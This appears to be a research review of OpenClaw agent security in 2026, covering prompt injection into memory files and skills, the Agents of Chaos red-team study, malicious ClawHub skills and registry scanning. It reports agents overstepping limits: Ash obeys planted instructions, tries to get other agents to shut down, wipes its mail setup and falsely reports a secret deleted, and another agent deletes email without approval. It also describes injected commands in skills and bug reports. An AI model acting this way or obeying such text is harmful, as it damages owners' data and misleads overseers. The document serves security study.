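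Cyera, which sells data-security products, cited the May counts in calling this "a live exposure surface, not a theoretical one". But those counts don't separate updated gateways from outdated ones, and Cyera describes what an attacker could do without naming any victims.

### Instructions in what the agent reads

Prompt injection works without an exposed gateway or a mistake in the code. The security news site BeyondMachines reported a demonstration in January 2026 in which researchers took under five minutes to make an agent forward email without permission. The agent had legitimate access to the mailbox, so the request would presumably have looked to the mail provider like any other from the owner.

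The effects can last much longer than the message that caused them. OpenClaw keeps the agent's instructions and long-term notes in text files that the agent can edit, and it adds these files to the model's input on every turn. If hostile text leads the agent to copy an instruction into one of them, deleting the original email or closing the web page won't remove that instruction.

*AutoRedClaw* (2026) measured how often a fixed set of attacks succeeded with four models. Attacks on OpenClaw's memory file succeeded in 53 to 73 percent of 30 cases, depending on the model. For skills, the range was wider, from 23 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77 percent with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Memory-file attacks on Nanobot, a smaller alternative to OpenClaw, succeeded about as often as those on OpenClaw, at 57 to 73 percent.

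In the memory tests on OpenClaw, the agent also kept doing its ordinary work in 87 to 90 percent of cases, so an owner might notice nothing wrong. These percentages come from attacks that researchers designed to break agents. They don't measure how often an ordinary user's agent faces such an attack, and newer models may resist better.

### The Agents of Chaos study

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed public record of agents under attack. In February 2026 they connected six OpenClaw agents to the chat service Discord and gave them email accounts, file storage and unrestricted shell access. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers made ordinary requests of the agents and also tried to break them.

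One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to keep a link to the document in its memory file. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added harmful instructions disguised as holidays with special rules. Ash refused about half the time, but complied in every case after the researcher reworded the instructions. It tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down, and it removed people from the server because of a list of banned members planted in the same document.

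In other attacks, people simply asked the agents for what they wanted. One agent gave a stranger 124 email records, and then the full text of nine messages that had nothing to do with the stranger. Another refused to supply a Social Security number but forwarded the whole email that contained it (the researchers had planted fictional data). Someone else changed their Discord name to match the owner of the agent Ash and opened a new private channel. Ash accepted the identity and deleted the files holding its memory and settings.

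Ash also did damage while carrying out a request. A researcher asked it to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting single messages, so it wiped its own mail setup after the researcher had approved this twice. It then reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the online mailbox, and the owner had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

The agents didn't always fail. Ash rejected more than 14 variations of an attempt to spread hostile instructions to other agents and refused to forge the sender of an email. Shapira counted ten vulnerabilities and six examples of safe behaviour among the sixteen published cases. These counts don't give a failure rate, because the team was looking for what could go wrong and didn't record every unsuccessful attempt.

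OpenClaw's maintainers objected to how the team presented these results. In OpenClaw's post on its security record, Steinberger complains that the team ran the agents in "sudo mode" (with administrator powers), with guardrails disabled and no sandboxing, and then wrote as if ordinary users had the same setup. He adds that OpenClaw is meant for one trusted person per agent.

The paper largely supports his account of the setup. The first version, dated 23 February, disclosed the unrestricted shell and said that some agents had administrator powers. Shapira and colleagues called these "project-specific choices" but didn't say explicitly that they were looser than the defaults. The revised version does, and it acknowledges that the setup didn't follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which warn against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent's chat channels.

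However, Steinberger's description of what users get was already out of date when he published it. His post cites figures from 30 April 2026, when the defaults already let shell commands run without approval or a sandbox. The research agents were in one way better isolated than an ordinary installation, because each had its own virtual machine, away from anyone's personal files.

The study still differs from normal use because of the administrator powers and, above all, the strangers in the chat. The cases in which someone talked an agent into handing over email are weak evidence about a personal agent that ignores unknown senders. The constitution case is more relevant. It began with a conversation, but the later instructions arrived through a document that the agent had agreed to consult, and a personal agent can also rely on documents that other people edit.

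### An agent that deleted its owner's email

Agents can cause losses without an outside attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote on X that an OpenClaw agent had deleted email from her inbox. She had told it to suggest what to delete or archive and wait for her confirmation, but it started deleting without it. Messages from her phone telling it to stop had no effect, so she had to run to the computer to halt it.

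Yue had tried the same routine on a small test inbox, where it worked. She attributed the failure to the much larger size of her real inbox, which made the conversation too long for the model to take in at once. OpenClaw then summarized the earlier part and lost the instruction to wait.

An approval prompt that covered the mail tool would have stopped the deletion even after the model lost the instruction. Yue works on making AI systems do what people intend, so inexperience with AI can't be the main explanation.

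### How many people have lost something?

Apart from malicious skills, Yue's deleted email is one of the few losses here with a named victim and a known cause. The damage in *Agents of Chaos* was real but small, and it affected people who had volunteered. The open control panels exposed private keys and conversations to strangers, which is a breach of privacy if anyone looked, but the reports don't establish how many people did or what they took.

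SecurityScorecard "correlated" 549 exposed instances with earlier breach activity. This doesn't establish that attackers were already getting into systems through OpenClaw, although Infosecurity Magazine presented it as a sign that they were. A breach may have happened before the owner installed the agent, and a rented server can have an address that previously belonged to another customer. Turner was more cautious, saying there was no shortage of adversaries who would want to target these machines "if they aren't already". He also predicted that criminals would try to assemble the machines into a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

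Criminals also exploited the project's fame. *Moltbot*, an article on the site FindSkill, describes a fake "ClawdBot Agent" extension for the code editor VS Code, which the security company Aikido flagged on 27 January. The extension worked as an AI assistant while silently installing a program that gave attackers remote access. Microsoft removed it from its marketplace. The article gives no number of victims. The attack didn't depend on the real agent's permissions, so it is limited evidence about the agent's design.

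Victims are hard to count. The February review of SecurityScorecard's report found no telemetry in OpenClaw's code to send usage data back to the project, so the maintainers can't see which installations have been attacked. Owners may not know either. A hijacked agent uses the same accounts and tools as before, and SecurityScorecard warned that abuse can blend into its normal activity. Someone who has copied an API key can run up charges for weeks while the agent keeps answering its owner's messages.

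## How quickly are the flaws found and fixed?

OpenClaw's maintainers have often fixed serious flaws within days of hearing about them, as they did with the four that Cyera reported. In mid-February 2026, Fort wrote that all 15 flaws AISLE had disclosed over the previous couple of weeks already had patches. These cases may not be typical, because researchers chose to publicise them. The project's own statistics include how many reports came in and how many the maintainers accepted, but not how long fixes take.

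### What the advisory totals count

A security advisory reports a flaw to a project's maintainers, who can publish the advisory or close it as invalid. OpenClaw counted 1,309 advisories between 10 January and 30 April 2026, about 12 a day. Its maintainers had published 535 (41 percent) and closed 746 (57 percent) as invalid, leaving 28 in neither group.

The maintainers rejected 95 of the 109 reports marked critical, or 87 percent, compared with 54 percent of the rest. Steinberger concludes that the scariest reports are the most likely to be nonsense, and his examples include a complaint that plugins run code. Labelling may explain part of the gap. If maintainers lower a real flaw from critical to high before publishing it, it no longer counts as critical, while an invalid report can keep its author's original label.

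Outsiders can normally count only published advisories. Gooding (2026), in *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking*, found 255 advisories on the project's page on 10 March. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, collected 470 up to 15 April.

| Date in 2026 | Published advisories | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | 73 | Fort |
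| 28 February | 223 | Suwansathit and colleagues |
| 10 March | 255 | Gooding |
| 15 April | 470 | Suwansathit and colleagues |
| 30 April | 535 | OpenClaw |

New advisories appeared fastest in late February, with 150 in 12 days. Over the next six and a half weeks, the pace fell to between five and six a day. Steinberger says fewer reports are arriving because the team has hardened the software. He may be right, but researchers may also have reported the easy-to-find flaws first or moved on to other projects.

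Maintainers normally publish an advisory once a fix is available, so a rising total of published flaws doesn't mean that more flaws are going unfixed. Jerry Gamblin, a security engineer, runs an independent tracker of OpenClaw's flaws. Gooding reports that Gamblin added the version that fixed each flaw after other researchers warned that people could misread the totals as counts of unfixed flaws.

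### Who decides what counts as a flaw?

According to OpenClaw's *Incident response*, the maintainers first confirm which component and version a reported flaw affects and whether the flaw crosses a trust boundary. A trust boundary is a control, such as a login, a sandbox or an approval prompt, that keeps one person or program from using another's powers. In May OpenClaw told researchers that a report counts as a security issue only if it demonstrates a way around one of these controls.

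If two flatmates with separate agents share an OpenClaw gateway, each agent can by default search and read the other flatmate's conversations unless it runs in a sandbox. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* lists this among the findings that maintainers close without action, although many people would call it a privacy flaw. The project assumes that everyone on a gateway trusts everyone else there.

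The maintainers need some rule of this kind, and other projects receive weak reports too. In January 2026, the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reported flaws. They had received a flood of reports that sounded technical but contained nothing an attacker could use.

However, weak reports aren't always wrong about the code. A maintainer of another program, quoted in *From the maintainers* by the security company Trail of Bits, says the AI-generated reports they usually receive tend to identify a real bug but are "almost always wrong about the security model of our project". If OpenClaw's reports are similar, many of the 746 rejected ones describe something the software does, and the disagreement is about whether it is dangerous. An independent review of a sample could show how many the maintainers were right to close, but rejected reports normally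 stay private.

Under this rule, bypassing an approval prompt counts as a flaw, but a default installation has no prompt to bypass. Adding a protection can therefore make owners safer and still raise the number of advisories. For the same reason, the total is a poor guide to the risk of running OpenClaw with its defaults.

### Where are the flaws?

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the 470 advisories by the part of the system they affected and by the type of attack, using the code changes that fixed them as evidence. Just over half affected either the gateway's connections (121, including seven critical and 47 high-severity flaws) or the code that receives messages from chat apps (119).

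OpenClaw had 15 connectors for chat apps, and each one checked senders in its own way. A common mistake was to identify people by something they could change, such as a display name. A stranger could pass as an approved sender by copying that person's name. AISLE's AI system found this flaw in the connector for Nextcloud Talk.

That system found the flaws behind 15 of the 73 advisories published by mid-February, more than any other source at the time. Fort rates one as critical, nine as high and five as moderate. Most were in the controls on who can reach the agent or run its tools, consistent with the larger study.

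Another 77 advisories concerned the list of approved commands. OpenClaw tried to recognise a command from its text, but a shell accepts many spellings of the same command. For instance, an attacker could split a command across two lines or shorten an option's name. A fix for one spelling does not block the others, so a single design decision produced many flaws.

Another 39 advisories concerned the sandbox. Together, the approved-command list and the sandbox account for about a quarter of the advisories, and a default installation now uses neither. Only 11 advisories concerned the text that the model reads, where prompt injection happens. That number is probably low more because of the maintainers' rule about prompt injection than because there is little danger.

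Suwansathit and colleagues trace many of the flaws to the way each part of OpenClaw separately determines whom to trust. They describe three flaws, each rated only moderate or high, that an attacker could combine to run code on the owner's computer without logging in. Fixing flaws one at a time does little to prevent such combinations. A shared set of permission checks would do more, but adding them would require redesigning code that changes every day.

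The totals also depend on where researchers look. Between the February and April counts, the number of chat-app flaws rose from 35 to 119, while the number in command checking rose from 46 to 77. It is more likely that researchers had started to examine the chat code more closely than that the code had become worse.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports 617 security findings across six open-source projects. That count isn't comparable with OpenClaw's advisories, because it combines several projects and comes from a study of whether anyone could reconstruct what an agent had done. The team also tested a remedy. They checked each action before it ran and kept a record that would reveal tampering, which added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, too short for anyone to notice. Such records would help owners find out whether someone had hijacked their agent.

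### What did the September audit find?

Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw in 2026 as part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that pays for security work on open-source software. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the project's own account, reports 24 confirmed flaws. Two were high severity, 16 medium and six low, and none was critical. The auditors used OpenAI's Codex to help find flaws, and human experts then reviewed the results.

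The maintainers fixed every "actionable" issue in version 2.0 and in 2026.7.33, a long-term support version. The word "actionable" may exclude findings they decided not to fix.

Several of the causes were familiar. In some cases OpenClaw checked one thing and then acted on another, as in the OpenShell flaws that Cyera had reported in April. GitLab's *GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9* (2026), a 2 July advisory, describes a similar mismatch in approval prompts. OpenClaw shortened very long commands on the screen, so an owner could approve and run a whole command after seeing only its harmless-looking beginning.

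The auditors also found that permissions didn't always carry over when an agent handled a request in several steps. Some parts of OpenClaw used different internal names for the same thing, so a rule written for one name presumably might not cover another. During long tasks, an agent could also keep using access that the owner had withdrawn after the task began.

The audit found no critical flaws, which is encouraging given that researchers had found seven in the gateway alone by mid-April. But an audit covers only what the auditors have time to examine, and the programme's standard offer is one engineer for one week. If OpenClaw received roughly that, 24 flaws is a lot, and another week would probably turn up more.

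How often separate researchers find the same flaws can be used to estimate how many remain. If two proofreaders mark mostly different errors in a text, there are probably many more. In mid-February the 73 published advisories carried only 75 credits in Fort's table, so researchers had hardly ever found the same flaw independently. This suggested that many flaws were still undiscovered, and 150 more advisories followed before the end of the month. The method is rough, since researchers may have worked on different parts of the code and maintainers may have closed repeat reports without giving credit. Even so, applying it to the autumn's reports would be more informative than another total.

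### What slows repair

In his post on OpenClaw's security record, Steinberger wrote that most of the maintainers had day jobs. He said an advisory used to mean stopping all other work, which was annoying five times a year and impossible 15 times a day. OpenClaw had no budget to pay people for reports and instead asked them, in its security policy, to send fixes.

Proposed fixes take time to review too. Maintainers told GitHub they had faced thousands of proposed changes and problem reports, and that some contributors ran automated systems with hundreds of changes open at once. Others copied people's work to earn badges showing how many of their changes the project had accepted, which the maintainers had treated as a sign of trustworthiness. The maintainers now look for screenshots, tests and the contributor's conversation with the AI that wrote the code, and they use AI for some of the reviewing.

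Users still have to install a fix once it is released, and most of the exposed instances in SecurityScorecard's February scan appeared to be out of date. The rapid releases make it hard to keep up. Updates can also break things, which gives owners whose agents work a reason not to update. Steinberger acknowledges that the team accepted some loss of function for people running OpenClaw on a single machine. The long-term support version should help, because such versions normally deliver fixes without new features.

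Companies may not learn that they need an update, because many of their scanning tools look for CVE numbers, the identifiers used in the main public catalogue of flaws. In March, 170 of OpenClaw's advisories had no CVE number. Gooding reports that when the security company VulnCheck offered to look into assigning them, one maintainer replied that GitHub's own advisories were fine for now.

The situation had improved by June, when *npm openclaw Vulnerabilities* listed 401 CVE records. Eleven had a publicly available method of attack, and none was on the list of flaws that the American cybersecurity agency CISA knows attackers have used. That fits the small number of confirmed victims, although CISA may never hear about attacks on home computers.

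### What outside help paid for

Companies have given OpenClaw mostly staff time, computing capacity and tools. OpenClaw lists the main contributions without putting a value on them.

| Supporter | What it provided |
|---|---|
| Tencent | Full-time maintainers for security, stability and ClawHub, and a direct way to exchange reports of flaws with its own security team |
| Nvidia | Engineers' time and work on the more restricted NemoClaw and the OpenShell sandbox |
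| OpenAI | Use of its models, and a tool that searches for flaws and fixes them |
| Microsoft and GitHub | Support through GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund |
| Blacksmith | Computers for testing changes |

One visible result is that Steinberger no longer publishes every release alone. A second person from the foundation now shares the work, and each release needs a sign-off. Automated tests also run the agent through tasks whenever someone proposes a change. GitHub's fund also gave maintainers security training and put them in touch with people facing the same problems. Josh Lehman, one of the maintainers, told GitHub that agents can do almost anything a maintainer asks, and that the training had taught him what to ask for.

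The audit programme deals with the large number of reports more directly. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, security engineers review findings before maintainers see them and help write the fixes. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week the engineers found hundreds of bugs and proposed 64 changes across 19 projects.

Even with this help, fixes lag behind discoveries. By November the programme had reported 2,055 issues in 72 codebases. Trail of Bits counted accepted patches for only 23 percent of them, and two-thirds had no patch yet. OpenClaw did much better if it had fixed everything that needed action by the time it announced the results, though some of the other projects may have joined recently and so had less time to fix theirs.

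### Did being open make OpenClaw safer?

Steinberger argues that OpenClaw became safer quickly because it was open. Outsiders did find many of its flaws, and some of them went on to help run the project. O'Reilly, who discovered the exposed control panels in January, became responsible for security and trust. Vincent Koc had nine advisories by mid-February, second only to AISLE, and is now the foundation's chief architect. He told GitHub that he turned to security to get Steinberger's attention after being ignored.

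Keeping the code private would not have prevented the flaws. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) report in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* that their team at IBM attacked two commercial closed-source agent products in 2025 and found weaknesses much like those in open-source agents.

One of the products helped developers fix bugs and could run only approved commands. Its makers had banned the command that deletes files but allowed "sed", a text editor that can also start other programs. An outsider could put instructions in a bug report, hidden from anyone reading the page, and wait for a developer to ask the agent for help. The instructions could then make the agent run any command on the company's servers. The product's makers had assumed that anyone who asked the agent to look at a report was consenting to whatever it did next.

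The IBM team had access to that product's code, which they said made the work faster, though they could have managed without it. This supports part of Steinberger's claim, since anyone can read OpenClaw's code and start looking for flaws immediately. Attackers have the same advantage, so openness makes people safer only if maintainers publish a fix, and owners install it, before attackers use the flaw.

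Fame probably mattered at least as much as openness to how quickly flaws were found and fixed. Most open-source programs never attract hundreds of reports in a few months, and few receive full-time staff from Tencent or an audit backed by OpenAI. Two closed products are also too few to show whether open agents improve faster than closed ones.

The evidence that OpenClaw's code improved is fairly strong. The maintainers fixed hundreds of acknowledged flaws, and a professional audit later found nothing critical. SecurityWeek (2026) described the patches as rapid but warned that flaws and risky configurations remained. But the maintainers apparently loosened the default for shell commands in the same months that they were repairing the controls around the agent.

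## What went wrong in the skill registry, and did scanning help?

Fixing OpenClaw's own code doesn't protect an owner who installs a malicious skill, and in January 2026 the project's registry, ClawHub, did almost nothing to keep such skills out. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill by uploading a file of instructions, according to Snyk (2026), a company that sells tools for finding software flaws. Nobody reviewed skills before publication, and publishers didn't have to sign them cryptographically, which would have let users check who released them. Once installed, a skill had all of the agent's permissions.

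ClawHub had fewer than 2,000 skills when it opened that month, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026). Snyk found that daily submissions rose from under 50 in mid-January to over 500 in early February.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

*ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January, when someone uploaded a fake trading bot. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from a single account.

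The security company Koi made the attack public the next day. Koi (2026) had audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 malicious. An OpenClaw agent that helped with the research narrates Koi's post, but a human researcher, Oren Yomtov, checked every finding. Koi attributed 335 of the skills to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

Most of these skills looked like ordinary tools, such as a program for summarising YouTube videos. Their documentation had a "Prerequisites" section that said the skill wouldn't work until the user installed something else. Windows users had to download an archive, which had a password so that antivirus software couldn't scan it, and run the program inside. Mac users had to copy a command from a web page and paste it into the Terminal. The attackers had encoded the command, so a reader couldn't easily see that it fetched a program from their server.

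On Macs, that program was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram chats, documents and keys for logging in to other computers. Antiy found that it also displayed a fake request for the owner's system password.

Antiy thinks the trick worked because people who run AI tools are used to installing extra components. The documentation also ran to 500 to 700 lines, and Antiy suspects an AI wrote it. Many of the skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, whose users were likely to have something worth stealing. Another 29 had names close to ClawHub's own, such as "clawhubb", to catch people who mistyped it. Underhill (2026) noted in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* that the attackers focused on people who ran OpenClaw continuously, often on a dedicated Mac mini.

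Some victims may never have pasted anything. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, some early skills included instructions for the agent to decode and run the command itself. An agent that doesn't need approval for shell commands could do this without its owner noticing. Some fake updaters also created a scheduled job that kept contacting the attackers after the owner had removed the skill.

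The six skills outside the main campaign used other methods. Two contained working code for searching a prediction market, with a line in the middle that gave the attackers remote control of the computer. Another looked like a weather tool but sent the file holding the agent's API keys to an outside website.

Nobody has a reliable count of the victims. Tencent reports 247,693 installations and $2.3 million in stolen cryptocurrency but cites no source for either figure. Antiy found 60 malicious skills still available on 5 February, which had been downloaded a total of 14,285 times.

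Download counts were also easy to fake. According to Tencent, the security company Silverfort found in March that anyone could raise a skill's count by sending repeated requests, without logging in. Silverfort used this to push its own test skill, a fake Outlook connector that leaked data, to the top of ClawHub's rankings. Agents that chose skills for themselves preferred those with the most downloads, so a false count could mislead agents as well as their owners.

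### What the audits counted

Several other teams examined ClawHub within days of Koi. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, had just added an AI model that reads skills. It reported its results in *From Automation to Infection* (2026). *ClawdPwned*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, judged skills against a list of common risks in language-model software compiled by the security non-profit OWASP.

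| Source | Date in 2026 | Sample | What counted as malicious | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | Attacks that a researcher had checked | 341 (11.9 percent) |
| VirusTotal | 2 February | More than 3,016 skills | Deliberate harm, such as delivering malware | Hundreds, including 314 from one publisher |
| Antiy | 5 February | The registry's whole history, including removed skills | Malware, data theft and false installation steps | 1,184 packages from 12 accounts |
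| Snyk | 5 February | 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh, another marketplace | Malicious content that a person had confirmed | 76 (1.9 percent) |
| *ClawdPwned* | Early 2026 | 2,556 skills | "Likely malicious" under the OWASP list | 49 (1.9 percent) |
| Koi, update | 16 February | More than 10,700 skills | Malicious skills found in continued scanning | 824 (about 7.7 percent) |

Timing explains part of the sixfold gap between Koi's first rate and Snyk's. The maintainers announced on 3 February that they had removed the malicious skills they knew about, so Snyk was sampling a partly cleaned registry. Antiy's total is so high partly because it included removed skills. Antiy also counted "packages" and may have included several versions of the same skill.

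Copies matter even more, because two accounts uploaded 1,067 of Antiy's 1,184 packages, or 90 percent. A rate of 12 percent therefore mostly reflects how many near-identical skills a few people managed to upload before anyone stopped them. It doesn't mean that one author in eight was dishonest, or that a careful user had a one-in-eight chance of picking a bad skill.

The definitions differ too. Besides its 76 malicious skills, Snyk found 534 with at least one critical problem and 1,467 with a flaw of any severity, including API keys that careless authors had left in the text. In its headline, Snyk called all 1,467 "malicious payloads" and said that 36 percent of skills contained prompt injection, but its own results put the figure at 2.6 percent of ClawHub skills. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), Snyk's technical account of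 the audit, separates confirmed malicious skills from those with flaws.

It can be hard to tell a malicious skill from a reckless one. The 49 skills in *ClawdPwned* include "buy-anything", which collects full credit card details and makes purchases by itself. It could be an attempt at theft or a badly designed shopping tool.

Koi's first figure is the best estimate of how bad the registry was at its worst, because Koi covered every skill before the main clean-up and a person checked the findings. Bitdefender's estimate for the first few weeks was higher, about 17 percent of the skills it analysed. All these companies except the registry's own partners sell protection against such attacks, which gives them a reason to overstate the problem, but their lists overlap. Antiy and Snyk named three of the same publishers, and Koi's list includes skills that Snyk traced to one of them.

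### How ClawHub checks a skill now

The maintainers first responded by adding a button for reporting skills. Each user could have up to 20 open reports, and ClawHub automatically hid any skill that at least three people had reported. Antiy called this necessary but far from sufficient, since someone had to notice a bad skill before anyone could report it.

Automatic scanning began later in February. At first, OpenClaw scanned skills only after publishing them, so people could install a skill before it was checked. Since 1 June, OpenClaw has checked every new version before publishing it.

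ClawHub first packs the skill's files into an archive and computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anything in the archive changes. It can then look up whether VirusTotal has already analysed an identical archive. The fingerprint only shows whether two copies are the same, so it can't establish that a skill is safe. It protects users only if their software checks it during installation, and GitLab's *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp* (2026), a 9 April advisory, reported that OpenClaw could install plugins from ClawHub without enforcing this check. Signing was still only a proposal at the end of May.

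VirusTotal then compares the files with known malware using about 70 antivirus engines, and an AI model summarises what the skill does. In February, ClawHub approved skills that the model considered benign, put a warning on those it considered suspicious and blocked those it considered malicious. It also rescanned every active skill daily. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes the current system, which uses VirusTotal's results as evidence for a later decision.

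Static analysis then searches the text and code for risky patterns without running anything. It looks for commands that delete files, for example, or code that reads stored passwords. Its findings no longer appear publicly or block a skill by themselves.

SkillSpector, a scanner made by Nvidia, looks for problems that antivirus software wasn't built to find. It combines fixed rules with a language model to detect hidden instructions, excessive permissions and differences between what a skill claims to do and what it does. Its findings are advisory, because a skill can need broad access for a good reason.

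Tencent's scanner, A.I.G, was added after the release of OpenClaw 2.0. It checks the instructions in skills, but not in plugins, for known patterns of weakness. Version 0.2.1 couldn't inspect compiled Python code, so ClawHub rejects skills containing such files until Tencent fixes the problem.

ClawScan, ClawHub's own system, makes the final decision. It gives a language model the results of the other checks, along with the skill's files, origin and moderation history. The model mainly judges whether the skill's name, description, requested access and contents are consistent with each other. For example, a skill for posting to social media should need the owner's login, but a calculator shouldn't.

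Users see an audit status and a risk level. The status, such as "Pass", "Review", "Warn" or "Malicious", indicates how to respond, and the risk level describes how much power the skill has if it works as intended. A legitimate publishing skill might get "Review" with medium risk. Each skill also comes with a Skill Card, a summary of its publisher, origin and abilities that ClawHub verifies independently.

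After a skill is published on ClawHub, signed-in users can report it as malicious or misleading, and moderators can hide it or ban its publisher. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes daily checks for signs of abuse by publishers. If the signs are strong enough, ClawHub sends a warning and may later act against the account automatically. These checks could help with mass uploads. Tencent found one account that had published 955 skills in three months, almost 11 a day, although it judged that they were generated automatically from templates, which isn't necessarily malicious.

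The appeals process has changed as well. In May, OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation* described how publishers could request a new scan with a single command. If a scan finds a version malicious, the publisher can now download the results, fix the skill and upload a new version. Banned publishers can use an appeal form.

Outsiders have a limited view of ClawHub's failures because OpenClaw doesn't normally disclose flaws in the service, including its scanning and moderation, unless they affected users or require users to act.

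### Why instructions are harder to scan than code

An antivirus engine works best when it can recognise a harmful file. VirusTotal describes a ClawHavoc skill called "Yahoo Finance" that no engine flagged, because the package contained almost no code. The skill only told people to download malware from other websites. The AI model identified the danger because it read those instructions.

A language model can catch attacks that signatures miss, but this requires judging intent. A legitimate skill might reasonably include the instruction "Download this helper program before you start", which could also be the whole attack in a malicious skill. Attackers can also reword the instruction in countless ways, so blocking one sentence achieves little.

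The registry's own data illustrate this ambiguity. In May, SkillSpector reported possible data exfiltration, meaning that a skill sends data elsewhere, in 1,196 skills that ClawScan rated clean and 996 that it rated suspicious. A skill that emails its owner a summary of their inbox has to send private data, which is a problem only if the owner doesn't know about it or the data goes to the wrong address.

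The scanning model also reads the attacker's text, so it is presumably vulnerable to prompt injection. A publisher could try to write instructions that make it approve the skill.

Scanning can miss a malicious skill that fetches its harmful content only when it runs. Snyk found that 2.9 percent of ClawHub skills, and 21 percent of the samples it confirmed as malicious, fetched instructions or code from an external source when they ran. The publisher can keep harmless content at that source during the scan and replace it later. A daily scan of the package wouldn't detect the change, because the package would stay the same.

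Running each skill in a sandbox and watching what it does would catch more of these cases, but ClawHub says in its audit results that ClawScan doesn't run the skill. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Erichsen and colleagues consider such tests the most accurate way to assess a skill, though costly for a whole registry. The tests could still miss a malicious skill that did nothing harmful until a certain date or until it found a cryptocurrency wallet.

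### Did the checks work?

The checks probably stopped most of the crude malware, but a careful attacker could still get past them in May. When Tencent scanned nearly 50,000 skills in April, most of the early, obvious malware was gone. Tencent supplies maintainers and a scanner to the project, so it isn't neutral, but the finding is plausible because VirusTotal is good at recognising files it has scanned before.

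Unit 42 provides the best evidence of what got through. It studied ClawHub from February to May and found five harmful skills that the registry hadn't blocked.

Two of them posed as assistants for TradingView, a service for following financial markets. They used the same false prerequisite as ClawHavoc, with a new server and a different data-stealing program. In mid-May, ClawHub rated one of them "Pass" and had no verdict on the other. This is the most worrying of the five cases because the attackers reused the best-known trick in the registry's history.

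A third skill went undetected by scanners because it was too big. Its author put the harmful command at the start of a text file and added 22 megabytes of meaningless characters after it. Many scanners skip very large files to save time. The security company JFrog publicly reported the skill in March, but in mid-May people could still download it and VirusTotal still rated it clean.

The other two contained no conventional malware. "Money-radar" offered advice on banks and brokers, but told the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and always use the referral links in it. The publisher could earn money from these recommendations and change them at any time. "Letssendit" told agents to pool their owners' cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet. According to Unit 42, the operator could then buy a new token cheaply before its public launch and sell it once the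 agents' activity had made it look popular.

ClawHub deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. These cases show that the checks could miss both old and new kinds of attack, but they don't give a failure rate, because Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined.

Tencent also found a skill that passed ClawHub's checks and could have given an attacker control of the computer. It was presented as a data recovery tool, but it downloaded content from a remote server, decoded it and ran the result. The script was named "poc", a common abbreviation for "proof of concept", so it may have been a researcher's test. The server no longer responded, so Tencent built a substitute to demonstrate the attack. Tencent's own scanner flagged the skill, which may be one reason ClawHub later adopted the scanner.

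### Why the scanners flag different skills

Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw foundation and Nvidia, compared VirusTotal, static analysis and SkillSpector on 67,453 skills at the end of May. They had expected substantial overlap among the three scanners but found little.

| Scanner | Skills flagged | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 | 7.7 percent |
| Static analysis | 4,434 | 6.6 percent |
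| SkillSpector | 32,856 | 48.7 percent |
| All three | 468 | 0.7 percent |

Scanners flagged 35,600 skills in total, but 82 percent of these were flagged by only one scanner. For any two scanners, at most 10.4 percent of the skills flagged by either were flagged by both.

These numbers understate the overlap. SkillSpector flagged about six times as many skills as VirusTotal, so their overlap couldn't have exceeded 16 percent even if SkillSpector had flagged everything that VirusTotal did. SkillSpector flagged 63 percent of the skills that VirusTotal flagged, only modestly more than the 49 percent it flagged overall, so the two scanners largely measure different things. Koc and colleagues reach the same conclusion and argue that a registry shouldn't rely on any one scanner.

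They also report that VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawScan rated malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 14. They add that the other 192 had no SkillSpector result. If that is correct, SkillSpector flagged all 14 that it assessed, so the low count is poor evidence that it misses malware.

The 206 malicious skills were 0.3 percent of the total, far below Koi's 12 percent in February. The registry had probably become cleaner, but the two figures aren't comparable. Koi's researchers looked for attacks themselves, whereas the later figure includes only skills that ClawScan had already caught. A malicious skill that ClawScan misjudged would count as clean or suspicious.

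A "malicious" rating also doesn't always mean that a skill attacks the person installing it. ClawScan gave this rating to "browse", a browser tool that openly advertised ways to get past the tests that websites use to block bots.

To measure how many attacks the system misses, people would have to check a random sample of skills, including those rated clean. Koc and colleagues used a language model's verdicts and hadn't yet released any human labels. They plan to have people check a set of skills, and suggest concentrating on those on which the scanners' results differed. That would help improve the scanners, but the sample could still miss attacks that no scanner detected.

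These measurements also predate A.I.G. OpenClaw says benchmark tests supported adding it, but a benchmark can't establish how many harmful skills still get through the complete process. Changes to the checks in the second half of 2026 are well documented, but there is very little information about whether the checks worked better as a result.

### What a false alarm costs

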